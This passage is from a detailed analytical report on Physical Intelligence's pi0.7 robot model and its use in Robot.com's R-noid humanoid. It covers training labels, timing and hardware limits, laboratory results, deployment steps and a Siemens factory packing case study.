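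The speed label is the recording's length. For the quality and mistake labels, human annotators score the recording from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake.

Suppose Physical Intelligence has 100 recordings of the sandwich task, of which 60 are clean, 30 clumsy and 10 end with the sandwich on the floor. Without labels, a model that imitates them perfectly does poor work 40 percent of the time. In symbols, it learns

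p(a | o) = Σ_m p(m | o) × p(a | o, m)

where *m* is the kind of recording. The labels let the model learn each p(a | o, m) separately. During operation the software always requests quality 5 and no mistake, so the movements should resemble the 60 clean recordings.

The other 40 still contribute by showing crumpled bags, slipping sandwiches and other situations that a skilled operator rarely gets into. Ai and colleagues credit this variety with making the model more robust. Because the mistake label applies to segments, a recording with a failed grasp can also contain a good example of how to recover from one. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) explains that without labels, such recordings could teach the model worse actions. In a clothes-folding experiment, adding lower-quality recordings helped the model trained with labels but could harm the one trained without them.

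Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on a wide range of data, including demonstrations from many robots, failed attempts, human corrections of robots as they worked, public robot datasets and videos filmed from a person's point of view. It also used pictures and questions from the web. The recorded movements did not all have to come from human operators. Some came from specialist versions of an earlier model, which Physical Intelligence had improved through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. π0.7 could learn their skills by imitation. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company considers this training recipe more important than the model's architecture.

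During training, the software randomly omits parts of the prompt so that the model also works with incomplete ones. It omits all the speed, quality and mistake labels in 15 percent of cases, and each of them individually in another 5 percent. It never omits the control mode, presumably because the same numbers mean different things as joint angles and as gripper positions.

Leaving labels out also lets the software exaggerate their effect. For tasks that need great dexterity, it can compute each refinement once with the labels and once without, then push the movement further in the direction the labels shift it. This method is called classifier-free guidance, and Ai and colleagues set its strength to moderate values between 1.3 and 2.2.

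During operation, the speed label is the 15th percentile of the task's recorded lengths, meaning only 15 percent of the recordings were faster. The label is rounded to the nearest 500 steps, or 10 seconds at 50 steps per second, so it suits long tasks better than the short ones R-noid performs. This is precise enough for peeling vegetables, for which the paper gives a label of 8,000 steps, or 160 seconds. But bagging one sandwich might take 5 seconds or nearly 15, and both would get the label 500. Robot.com could avoid this problem by treating a whole order as one recording or by using finer labels, but it has not described how it labels its data.

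### Generated pictures of the next goal

π0.7 can also receive subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. These images supply details about the grip that words leave out. "Pick up the sandwich" doesn't specify whether to hold it by the short or the long side, but a subgoal image might show the wrist camera's view with the sandwich held squarely between the fingers.

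A separate "world model" generates these images from the current camera views and the subtask. Physical Intelligence built it from BAGEL, an open image model with 14 billion parameters, and trained it further on robot recordings, human videos and image-editing data. Because BAGEL was trained on a huge range of web images, the world model can often depict actions that appear in no robot recording.

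A picture of the goal makes the action expert's task much easier because it only has to find the movement that leads from one image to the next. Training was so much faster with subgoal images that Ai and colleagues included them in only a quarter of the examples. Some of these images were real frames, either from the end of the subtask or from up to four seconds ahead. The world model generated others, so that π0.7 would learn to handle the imperfections in its images.

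The system requests new subgoal images when the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't changed. Generating a set takes 1.25 seconds, and the robot uses the old set until the new one is ready. That delay matters little when folding a shirt, but a subtask in fast packing may last only two or three seconds, so the new images could arrive when the gripper is already halfway to its target. The images are optional, and it is unknown whether R-noid uses them.

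### Timing

Most of Physical Intelligence's robots run at 50 steps per second, so a 50-step chunk covers one second. The model starts computing a new chunk every 15 or 25 steps (0.3 or 0.5 seconds), before the robot has finished the current one. The robot usually doesn't use the later part of each chunk, because a new chunk based on more recent images replaces it.

The model takes time to calculate each new chunk of movements. If the arm waits for the calculation, it stops at the end of every chunk. If it keeps moving and then switches abruptly, it jerks, because the new chunk starts from where the arm was when the cameras took their images. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) attributes both the pauses and the jerks to slow models. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that might spill hot coffee in someone's lap instead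 of handing it over.

π0.7 handles the delay by planning around it. While the calculation runs, the arm continues with the old chunk, and the model receives those remaining movements as part of its input. It then computes a continuation that joins on smoothly. In training, Physical Intelligence simulated delays of 0 to 12 steps, so π0.7 has practised with delays of up to 12 × 20 = 240 milliseconds.

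On an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip, the simplest version of π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds per chunk with three cameras. Adding memory and subgoal images raises this to as much as 127 milliseconds, or just over six steps. Both times are well within the 240 milliseconds.

These timings also limit how quickly the arm can react. Suppose a cook moves the bag just after the cameras take their images. The model won't receive new images for another 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then needs up to 0.127 seconds to compute a chunk, so the arm can keep heading for the bag's old position for up to 0.43 or 0.63 seconds. That delay is tolerable when a bag has moved but too long when a hand is in the arm's path, so R-noid needs a faster safety system that doesn't depend on π0.7.

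Robot.com has not published R-noid's control rate, which determines how long a given number of steps takes. Physical Intelligence runs a pair of UR5e industrial arms at 20 steps per second, so a 50-step chunk lasts 2.5 seconds and a 12-step delay lasts 600 milliseconds.

### The fit with R-noid's body

The robots in the paper have six-joint arms and grippers with two parallel jaws. R-noid's arms have seven joints. With a gripper on each, the two arms need 16 targets per step instead of 14, and the torso, neck and base could add another nine. Changing the number of inputs and outputs is easy, but teaching the model to use the extra joint is harder.

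The two control modes handle that joint differently. If π0.7 outputs joint angles, it has to set the elbow's position itself and needs recordings to learn good positions from. If it outputs gripper positions, conventional software calculates the angles and may make the elbow hit something. Ai and colleagues found little difference between the modes when they moved skills from one robot to another with earlier models, but they did not compare the modes on a body like R-noid's.

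Physical Intelligence's most impressive transfer was to the pair of UR5e arms, which folded shirts although the company had recorded no laundry folding on them. They are much longer and heavier than the arms in the folding recordings, so π0.7 had to grasp the cloth at a different angle. But like those arms, a UR5e has six joints and, in these experiments, a parallel gripper. The result is good evidence that π0.7 can adapt to arms of a different size and weight, but weaker evidence that it can use a seventh joint.

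Seven-joint arms were not entirely new to π0.7. Physical Intelligence mentions data from DROID, a public collection of recordings made with a Franka arm, which has seven joints. R-noid's makers can also add recordings from R-noid itself. Adapting π0.7 to R-noid's arms therefore looks like ordinary fine-tuning, though the amount of data it took is undisclosed.

R-noid's gripper may matter more than its joints in determining how much of π0.7's training it can use. *Product Specs* (2026), Robot.com's data sheet, lists the end effector only as "modular". If it has two parallel fingers, R-noid can use nearly everything π0.7 has learned about grasping. A suction cup would need far more new data because it picks things up in a completely different way.

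R-noid's cameras suit π0.7 fairly well. It has four, the most the model accepts, but one is on the chest, while the paper's mobile robots have one at the rear. If Robot.com keeps the published resolution of 448 pixels across, most of R-noid's image detail goes unused. A view one metre wide then has about 2 mm per pixel, which is enough to find a sandwich but poor for reading a small label. The wrist cameras get closer to objects and can make up for some of the lost detail. Ai and colleagues list no depth measurements among the model's inputs, so R-noid's depth cameras may serve other software.

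### On the robot or in the cloud

R-noid's AI module, Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, comes with 32 or 64 GB of memory, and Robot.com has not disclosed which version it uses. π0.7's 5 billion parameters take up 10 GB when stored at two bytes each, a common format. The model would fit in either version, though it would share the memory with everything else the Jetson runs.

The supporting models need much more. Physical Intelligence's own set-up shows the difference:

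| Component | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Hardware in the paper | Time per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, simplest version | 5 billion | 10 GB | One H100 | 38 ms |
| π0.7 with memory and subgoal images | 5 billion | 10 GB | One H100 | Up to 127 ms |
| World model | 14 billion | 28 GB | Four H100s | 1.25 s |

The high-level policy, also based on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, would take roughly another 8 GB of memory. Physical Intelligence does parts of the world model's calculation with one byte per number, but still uses four H100 GPUs to make it fast enough.

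Speed is the bigger obstacle. An H100 reads its memory about 10 to 16 times as fast as an AGX Orin, depending on the H100 version, and its advantage in arithmetic is at least as large. If the calculation slows down in proportion, the simplest version of π0.7 would take 400 to 600 milliseconds on the Orin instead of 38, well beyond the 240 milliseconds of delay used in training. The full version would take 1.3 to 2 seconds, and the robot would run out of movements before the calculation finished. These estimates are rough because software written for the Orin could run faster than simple scaling suggests.

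A compressed model might still run on board. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the memory needed and could make the calculation much faster. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, by 60 percent. Multiverse says the smaller versions ran on a Jetson with 8 GB of memory, where the original ran out, and scored higher on three public benchmarks. The report gives no running speed, which matters most for a moving arm. A newer computer would help too. Nvidia rates the Jetson Thor, which has 128 GB of memory, at up to 7.5 times the AI computing power of the AGX Orin.

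Physical Intelligence itself mostly runs its models on remote computers. The description of Y Combinator's podcast episode with co-founder Quan Vuong, *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026), states that the company runs its models in the cloud, not on the device. The blog post *The Cloud Ate the Robot* (2026) quotes Vuong as saying that the company does this for almost all of its robot evaluations, including the complicated demonstrations. The company's service for outside developers, *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), also runs customers' models on a hosted system.

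The model could also run locally, on a graphics processor in each robot, according to Modal (2026), the cloud provider that Physical Intelligence uses. Modal says its remote service adds only 10 to 15 milliseconds of network delay. With the full model's 127 milliseconds, the total is at most 142 milliseconds, or just over seven steps. To keep the delay this low, Modal built a permanent direct connection between robot and data centre, and Physical Intelligence chose data centres close to its robots. Modal is describing its own service, and the delay may be longer in a restaurant with crowded Wi-Fi.

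No published source shows where R-noid runs π0.7. *Robot.com Launches R-noid* mentions an on-board "control stack", which could include π0.7 or could equally be limited to navigation, camera processing and the controller that carries out finished chunks. Given the Jetson AGX Orin's speed and Physical Intelligence's usual practice, a stronger computer in the cloud or on the customer's premises most likely runs the model, while the Jetson handles the rest. The main alternative is that the Jetson runs a heavily compressed version of the model.

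A buyer should find out whether the model runs on the robot or remotely, because a remote model makes the arms dependent on the network connection. If the network fails just as the robot requests a new chunk of movements, the arm has 25 or 35 steps left from the old one. Those steps last 0.5 or 0.7 seconds, after which the arm must stop or hold its position. The robot would also continuously send out camera images of the workplace, which may require permission in a hospital or a food factory.

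### π0.7 and the "custom models"

The launch release names π0.7, while The Next Web reports that Chavez has spoken of custom models in development since 2025. These can both be true because a name like π0.7 covers both a design and a particular set of parameters. Fine-tuning keeps the design but adjusts the published model's parameters, θ, using new recordings. A model fine-tuned for R-noid's seven-joint arms and a customer's lunch bags is therefore still recognisably π0.7 as well as a custom model.

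Physical Intelligence did not publish π0.7 until April 2026, so the work in 2025 probably began with an earlier model, such as π0.5, unless Robot.com had early access. The partners could then have reused their R-noid recordings to adapt π0.7 when it was ready. As of late October, π0.7 was still the newest model named on Physical Intelligence's home page.

It is unclear how many custom models Robot.com has. The company advertises one model for packing, picking and folding, which could be a single R-noid version for all customers or a starting point from which it makes a separate version for each site. With a single version, what a robot learns in one kitchen could improve robots in others. Separate versions are easier to tune to one job, but Robot.com would have to maintain and test each of them, and a version trained narrowly on one counter may lose some of π0.7's general abilities.

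## Laboratory tests of π0.7

Physical Intelligence ran all the published experiments on π0.7. It used its own robots, not R-noid, and compared π0.7 with its own earlier models. Ai and colleagues give exact scores only for a shirt-folding experiment and show the other results as bars without numbers. In general, they report success rates that often exceed 90 percent on tasks in the training data, and rates of 60 to 80 percent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They don't state how many attempts the robots made, so readers cannot calculate margins of error.

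### Espresso, boxes and laundry

The first experiments tested π0.7 on tasks in its training data. Physical Intelligence compared it with specialist versions of an earlier model, π0.6, each tuned to a single task through reinforcement learning. π0.7 had no extra training for any one task.

In two of the four tasks, the robot took laundry from a basket, folded it and stacked it. One used T-shirts and shorts, the other button-up shirts, which are harder to fold. For the espresso task, it had to tamp the coffee, lock the filter holder into the machine, make a double espresso and put the cup on a saucer. The last task was to turn a flat piece of cardboard into a box without seriously damaging it.

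Physical Intelligence measured throughput, in successes per hour, as well as success rate, because a robot can be reliable but slow. For example, a robot that attempts 40 boxes an hour and gets 90 percent right would have a throughput of 36, while one that attempts 30 and gets them all right would have a throughput of 30.

Ai and colleagues found π0.7 competitive with the specialists on all four tasks, and its throughput was higher for button-up shirts and boxes. This supports Robot.com's plan to use one model for several jobs. They report throughput only as a ratio to the specialist's, so a buyer can't work out how many boxes an hour to expect.

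π0.7 also came close to specialists on six other tasks, including peeling vegetables, replacing a bin bag and making a peanut-butter sandwich. Here the score was task progress, which gives points for each completed step. The sandwich was worth nine points, some of them for cutting it diagonally and putting the knife back on the plate. Partial credit is useful to researchers, but a customer whose lunch bag lacks the drink has received the wrong order.

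Other tasks required memory, such as putting exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder. π0.7 did as well as or better than versions of π0.6 that had a memory system and extra training for these tasks. Packing an order with three sauces poses a similar problem, because the robot has to remember the first two once they are out of sight in the bag.

### Where the performance came from

To find out which parts of the training mattered, Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.7 without the speed, quality and mistake labels and another without the recordings from earlier models' test runs. Both did worse than the full model on all four main tasks, and the gap was widest in throughput.

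π0.7 equalled the specialists partly by imitating them, because the test-run recordings it learned from included their attempts. A job such as packing lunch bags may have no specialist to imitate unless someone trains one first.

Physical Intelligence tested the labels in a clothes-folding experiment. It ranked its human recordings by quality and speed, then trained one model with labels and one without on each of four sets: the best 30 percent, the best 50 percent, the best 80 percent and all of the recordings. The models with labels kept improving as weaker recordings were added. This matters for Robot.com because recordings from a busy workplace will vary in quality.

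### Instructions in unfamiliar rooms

Physical Intelligence next tested the robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that did not appear in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, a robot received three to six instructions in a row for jobs such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did.

That share is for single instructions. If a robot follows each instruction 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a six-step sequence only 53 percent of the time.

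All three models could pick up a spoon when told to, but π0.7 was clearly better when asked to pick up the object a person would use to eat soup. Generated subgoal images improved its results further.

Physical Intelligence used two "reverse" tasks to test whether π0.7 would follow instructions that contradicted its training data. In the training recordings, robots clearing a table put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. For the test, the company asked a robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. It also asked a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although it had only collected recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both tasks, but it needed subgoal images to succeed at the microwave task.

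A packing robot faces this problem whenever an order is unusual. For example, after packing napkins in a thousand bags, it has to leave them out when a customer doesn't want any.

### Moving a skill to another robot

Other experiments tested π0.7 on robots for which Physical Intelligence had no recordings of the task. The difficulty depended on how much the robots differed:

| Task | Robot in the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
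|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack, nesting food containers | Pair of large UR5e arms | Small two-armed robot | π0.6 and π0.7 did well, π0.5 did poorly |
| Putting two shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the others |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Small two-armed robot | Pair of UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

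The grocery-bag task is the closest to R-noid's packing work. In the recordings, people steered one arm to hold the bag open and the other to insert the shirt. π0.7 had only one arm to control, so it could not copy this method and instead picked up the shirts and placed them in the bag. Ai and colleagues consider this a strategy the model found for itself.

For the shirt-folding task, Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 with ten of its most experienced human operators. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience and knew the small robot well, but they had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each operator made three attempts without practicing first, starting with the shirt flat on the table. An attempt could earn three points for the folds and three for the quality of the result, and only a full six counted as success.

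| | π0.7 with subgoal images | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80.6% |
| Average progress, all attempts | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Average progress, failed attempts (calculated) | 28% | 53% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Each success counts as 100 percent progress, so successes contribute 80 of π0.7's 85.6 percentage points. The other 5.6 come from the 20 percent of attempts that failed, which therefore averaged 28 percent progress. When people failed, they had typically made about 50 percent progress.

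The near-identical success rates are also imprecise. With only 30 human attempts, a measured rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 63 and 90 percent. The reported human rate of 80.6 percent doesn't match 30 attempts, since 24 successes would give 80.0 percent and 25 would give 83.3 percent. It does match 25 successes in 31 attempts, so one attempt may have gone uncounted.

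The comparison shows that π0.7 can roughly match experts who are using an awkward, unfamiliar machine. Those experts would probably improve with an hour's practice, and any of them could fold a shirt far better by hand.

### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence had not deliberately recorded robots loading an air fryer. When it told a robot to load a sweet potato into one, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge.

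A person then coached the robot with spoken steps such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". π0.7 still computed every movement, so this was not teleoperation. The robot did much better with coaching. After several sessions, Physical Intelligence used the spoken instructions to train the high-level policy, the model that splits a job into steps. The robot could then do the task without a coach and scored about as well as it had with one. The same method worked for four other tasks, including toasting a bagel and scooping rice into a cooker.

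Live in the Future's *Physical Intelligence Trained Its Robot on 2 Air Fryer Episodes* reports, citing a TechCrunch interview, that the success rate rose from 5 percent to 95 percent after researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation of the task. Neither figure appears in the paper. If the figures are right, results depend heavily on who writes the instructions, and a restaurant manager may not write them as well as the people who built the model.

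Live in the Future also writes that π0.7 cooked the sweet potato. The test's four points were for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so a robot could get full marks without switching the fryer on.

### New combinations or familiar examples?

Ai and colleagues present the air-fryer result as a sign of compositional generalization, which means combining known skills to do a new task. The dispute is over how new the air-fryer task was.

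Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, along with material from the public DROID collection. The company describes these as quite different from the test, but The Decoder points out that the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Together, the recordings cover opening, filling and closing the fryer. The only other scored step is picking up an object, which is about the most common action in robot data.

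π0.7 could not simply replay these recordings, which suggests that it combined what it had learned from them. The recordings showed different robots from the one in the test. The DROID clip had a single arm and a bottle, while the test used a sweet potato and a mobile robot with two arms. The researchers also found no recording of the whole sequence.

Another experiment gives this view some support. Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random fifth. The version that lacked the varied data did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks. Variety therefore helps, but possibly because varied data is more likely to include a close match to the new task. Physical Intelligence has not published a more direct test, which would be to remove every air-fryer recording, retrain the model and repeat the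 task.

Ai and colleagues concede that they cannot be certain which tasks are new to the model, since the training data may include a related skill under another label or as part of another job. They argue that "remixing" familiar skills is the essence of compositional generalization, and that the practical benefit is the same either way. Live in the Future notes that Physical Intelligence has not disclosed the size or composition of its training data, so outsiders cannot check how closely the training examples resemble the test tasks.

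Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup* that once a model starts remixing skills, its capabilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". The published experiments don't establish this. That would require training models on several different amounts of data and measuring how each performs on new tasks.

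There is good evidence that π0.7 can recombine familiar actions on a different robot, but only weak evidence that it can produce an unfamiliar one. Recombining familiar actions is enough for most packing, which is largely grasping things and putting them down. Unusual movements, such as peeling one paper bag off a tight stack, are likely to be harder and may need their own recordings.

### Independent tests and rival models

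There are no known independent tests of π0.7. Outside researchers have mostly tested Physical Intelligence's older models, which they can download. Physical Intelligence lists Robot.com among the companies using its service for outside developers, but that doesn't indicate how well the models work for Robot.com.

The older models do poorly on a simulated benchmark from Nvidia. In one set of 420 trials, π0 succeeded 27 times and a variant called π0-FAST 98 times. π0 dates from October 2024, so these results are a poor guide to π0.7.

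*RoboDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark, cites the π0.7 paper. It covers 30 models, 42 simulated tasks and 18 real-robot tasks, but no π0.7 score from it is known either.

Rivals have advanced quickly since π0.7 came out in April. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models, which control a robot by writing code, now hold the top two places in its index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every model built for robots. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, is favored by about 100 to 1 to outscore π0 on the same benchmark. Nine of the top ten models came out within the previous three months, so π0.7, which is older, could hold at most the one remaining place.

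A language model still isn't a better choice for R-noid today, because it would be too unreliable, slow and expensive for packing restaurant lunches. Playground found that the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing charges. If progress continues at the pace since September, Playground projects that in a year the best model will complete nine in ten, taking three minutes and costing $12 for each.

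Independent results would be valuable because small changes in a test can alter the outcome. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which introduces a multi-site benchmark, lists object placement, camera position and lighting among the differences that make robot tests hard to compare. Public rankings have weaknesses too. RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare pairs of models, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some volunteer teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished.

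### How far the results apply to R-noid

The tests match some of R-noid's jobs much better than others:

| R-noid's job | Closest tests | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | T-shirts, shorts, button-up shirts, towels | Hotel sheets are far larger |
| Packer | Building boxes, putting shirts in a grocery bag | Food can spill or get crushed |
| Picker | Picking out a described object on a crowded desk | Warehouse shelves are deeper and hold many similar items |
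| Restaurant Assistant | Espresso, sandwiches, air fryer | Staff work close by and orders come in quickly |
| Host | None | The job is mainly conversation and navigation |

The evidence is strongest for folding small items and assembling cardboard boxes, both of which Robot.com lists among the Packer's tasks. π0.7 matched specialists at both on the robots it was trained for. R-noid has different arms, so without extra training each job would be a new pairing of task and robot, and the 60 to 80 percent range is the better guide.

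Robot.com gives the model extra training for each site, which should raise its success rate. If R-noid packs 400 bags in a shift, a success rate of 70 percent leaves 120 for a person to fix, while 95 percent leaves 20. Finding R-noid's actual rate would require tests on the robot itself that last for hours. Ai and colleagues report no test in which a robot worked a whole shift.

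## Preparing the robot for a customer's site

*Robot.com Launches R-noid* says the company can take the robot from a first site visit to autonomous work in "as few as eight to twelve weeks". That describes a good case, not an average, and Robot.com hasn't published how long any installation took. Co-founder David Rodriguez also says in the release that no other humanoid platform can put a robot to work within weeks of the first conversation, but he offers no comparison with competitors.

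### From the first visit to the first shift

Robot.com has a "five-phase engagement model" but has not published the phases. The press accounts of Chavez's interview with Business Insider give a rough order of work, and the launch release adds simulation without saying where it fits in:

| Step | What happens | What Robot.com has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Staff inspect the premises | The eight to twelve weeks start here |
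| Choice of tasks | They decide which jobs to automate | 19 tasks on offer, no list |
| Data collection | A person steers the robot through the task | Several hours to about 50 |
| Fine-tuning | The model trains on the recordings | No duration |
| Simulation | Engineers test the robot in Isaac Sim | No duration or pass mark |
| Installation | R-noid starts work, with remote support | About 70 percent autonomy at first |

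Robot.com's five-phase model is probably more general than these steps, because the company also uses it for its delivery and advertising robots, which have no arms to train.

The choice of tasks strongly affects every later step. Agility Robotics, a rival that makes two-legged humanoids, begins by asking whether the work is repetitive and whether a humanoid is the right solution, according to its *Agility’s Humanoid Deployment Process*. R-noid's limit of 4 kg per arm rules out some jobs, such as lifting cases of drinks.

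### What Formic does

Formic, Robot.com's deployment partner, offers on its website to design and run robot pilots for medium-sized manufacturers that have no robotics team, at a fixed monthly price that includes support and software updates. It doesn't make the robots itself. Automated Warehouse's *Mariani Fruits deploys Formic palletizing system* describes how Formic supported the installation of robots that stack goods on pallets at a fruit packer and trained the packer's technicians to restart them after a fault.

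Formic also takes on risks that a buyer would normally carry. If a customer's requirements change, Formic handles the reprogramming, according to *The Robot Graveyard Problem*, an article on a site that interviews company founders. Under those terms, a food factory that switched to a new carton would not pay to retrain the robot. Neither company has said whether the terms apply to R-noid.

Formic is more cautious about humanoids than Robot.com is. It describes them as moving into "narrowly-scoped customer pilots" and lists humanoids in production among the services coming in 2026 and 2027. Formic's customers are mostly factories, so Robot.com probably handles golf courses and restaurants itself.

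### Teaching the robot through a VR headset

*Product Specs* lists two operating modes for R-noid, autonomous and "VR teleoperated". In the second, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the arms. Robot.com has not described its software, but most such systems work similarly.

The operator holds a controller in each hand, and the headset tracks where the controllers are and which way they point. To take over an arm, the operator squeezes a grip button. From that moment, the software computes

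gripper target = gripper position at the squeeze + (controller position now − controller position at the squeeze)

If the operator's hand moves 10 cm to the left, the gripper does too, wherever the hand started. Engineers call this a clutch. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* explains that it lets the operator take control without jerking the arm. When the operator lets go of the button, the arm stays where it is while they move back to a comfortable position, as when someone lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk.

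The software then works out which joint angles will bring the gripper to its target and chooses a position for the elbow. If Robot.com trains the model on joint angles, the model will learn the software's elbow positions along with the operator's hand movements.

While the operator controls the robot, a computer saves the camera images, joint positions and commands. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots run at 50 steps per second. At that rate, one minute of packing yields 3,000 steps, each pairing what the cameras recorded with what the operator made the robot do next.

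A weakness of this method is that the operator can't feel what the gripper is touching. In *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* (2026), Nikita Rudin, who heads the robotics company Flexion, argues that operators also judge depth poorly, so they move slowly and overcorrect, and the robot then learns from someone struggling with a controller. The speed and quality labels that π0.7 uses help the model favour the better recordings, but they can't add a sense of touch.

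The roboticist Rodney Brooks considers that gap fundamental. According to Fortune (2026), he notes that AI developers have long experience with speech and images but "do not have such a tradition for touch data". He concludes that today's humanoids will not learn to be dexterous. Brooks has a stake in this, as a co-founder of iRobot and later of the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI. His main targets are Tesla and Figure AI. His objection is weaker against R-noid's simpler jobs, but an operator packing a soft sandwich may not notice that the robot is gripping too hard until it has flattened the bread.

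### What 50 hours amounts to

Chavez's figure of 50 hours applies only to some tasks, because the amount of data depends on the task's complexity. Hong puts the lower end of the range at several hours. Fifty hours would be 3,000 one-minute recordings, or 9 million steps at 50 steps per second.

Collecting the data takes longer than 50 hours, because someone has to empty the bag, put the food back and discard failed takes. Arnold (2026), in *VR teleoperation as a robot-data collection rig*, reports getting three hours of data from about five hours of work. At that rate, 50 hours of data would take

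50 × 5/3 ≈ 83 hours of work

or about two weeks for one full-time operator. This is one person's experience on one day, so the true figure could differ a lot. Still, it suggests that data collection for a single task fits comfortably within eight weeks.

There might not be enough time to prepare R-noid for several tasks. The 50 hours of recordings are for one task, and a restaurant could want the robot to pack bags, load delivery robots and prepare workstations. If each task needed 50 hours and none of the recordings helped with the others, one operator would need more than six weeks. Robot.com could use several robots and operators at once, or start with one task and add the rest later.

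It is also unclear where Robot.com makes the recordings. A working kitchen would provide realistic clutter and lighting, but the robot would take up counter space while it learns. A copy of the counter in a workshop would avoid that problem but would be somewhat less realistic.

### Testing in Isaac Sim

Robot.com tests its robots in Isaac Sim, an Nvidia program that builds a virtual copy of a robot and its surroundings. The program computes how objects move and collide and what the robot's cameras would see. For a packing table, engineers could check that the arms reach every bin and the elbows clear the shelf above, and move the table if they don't.

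The same program can produce training data. In NVIDIA's *Teleoperation Synthetic Data Generation*, a person with a VR headset steers a simulated robot, and the software records the motion and replays it to create new examples. NVIDIA's *Building a synthetic motion generation pipeline for humanoid robot learning* describes another set of NVIDIA tools that generates extra movements from the recorded ones and varies the background and lighting. Deliberately varying the simulated scene is called domain randomization, and NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Real Strategy 1* recommends it for making a dataset varied enough to be useful on a real robot.

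If an operator records 100 demonstrations and the software recreates each one with ten arrangements of the objects under five kinds of light, the result is 5,000 examples. These are less useful than 5,000 real recordings because they all come from the same 100 performances. Simulation is also less accurate for soft objects, such as paper bags and lettuce, than for rigid boxes. Nvidia has a commercial reason to promote the approach because it sells the processors that run these programs. Robot.com mentions Isaac Sim only for testing, so it may not use simulated training data for R-noid.

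### A packing job at a Siemens factory

The closest public parallel to Robot.com's process comes from Siemens. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes adapting π0.5, the older Physical Intelligence model, to one packing job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. A robot had to take a transparent bag (containing a manual and a cable) from a pile and push it into the free space in a cardboard box that already held a product. The box had to close flat, so nothing could stick up above the product.

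The team used two industrial arms with parallel grippers and steered them with a Meta Quest 3 headset. It began in a laboratory copy of the workstation, where it made around 900 recordings and found that two techniques people use, shaking the bag to settle its contents and curling it to fit the space, didn't work. Both movements were hard to perform consistently by remote control, and π0.5 has no memory to keep track of repeated shakes. The engineers settled on a simpler method. One arm lifted the bag, let gravity settle the contents and put the bag in the box. The other arm then pushed in anything that stuck out and pressed the bag flat.

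They then had about two weeks on the factory floor. They started with easy conditions and made them harder in each round:

| Stage | Conditions | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Few bags, contents settled, every bag easy to grasp | 693 |
| Round 2 | Some bags need moving before the robot can grasp them | 199 |
| Round 3 | Dense piles and jumbled bags, as in production | 1,401 |
| Recovery, between rounds | Failed grasps, several bags at once, poor placement | 242 |

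The 2,535 recordings totaled about ten hours, an average of 14 seconds each. At that length, Chavez's 50 hours would contain nearly 13,000 recordings. After each round, the engineers reviewed every recording, removed the faulty ones, retrained the model and tested it. The model had to succeed at least 70 percent of the time before they moved on.

In the final tests, the robot tried to empty bins of 30 bags, with one minute for each. Zhu and colleagues write that the success rates "did not meet expectations." They don't publish the rates, but their breakdown of the errors allows an estimate. In one of the two trials under full production conditions, poor grasps occurred in 7.7 percent of the failed attempts. With at most 30 attempts, that must be one of 13 failures or two of 26. If the robot made all 30 attempts, it packed either 17 or four bags correctly. Seventeen, or 57 percent, seems more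 likely because the model had reached 70 percent under easier conditions.

In 65 percent of the failures, part of the contents stayed on top of the product. In 23 percent, the robot picked up several bags at once, often because it couldn't distinguish one transparent bag from the next. Many errors started because a camera had a poor view. The wrist camera, for example, viewed the box from a steep angle with much of it hidden. More recordings from the same cameras would not necessarily have fixed that.

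The engineers also had to work hard on the remote-control software. When the picture lags behind the arm, the operator reacts to a scene that has already changed, and the recordings are jerky. For future projects, the engineers recommend letting the model run until it makes a mistake and then having a person take over. In Erlangen, an operator steered the robot into each failure on purpose, and those failures may not have resembled the ones the model produced by itself.

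This result is a warning for Robot.com. It is credible because Siemens sells factory automation and had no obvious reason to make it look hard. The job was as narrow as anything R-noid does. Robot.com, however, may collect five times as much data, and π0.7 is a better model whose memory might make shaking the bag possible. A person can also step in remotely when the robot fails. The Siemens study makes it plausible that a robot can be attempting a new packing job within weeks, but much less certain that it will do the job reliably by then.

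### When the menu or the lighting changes

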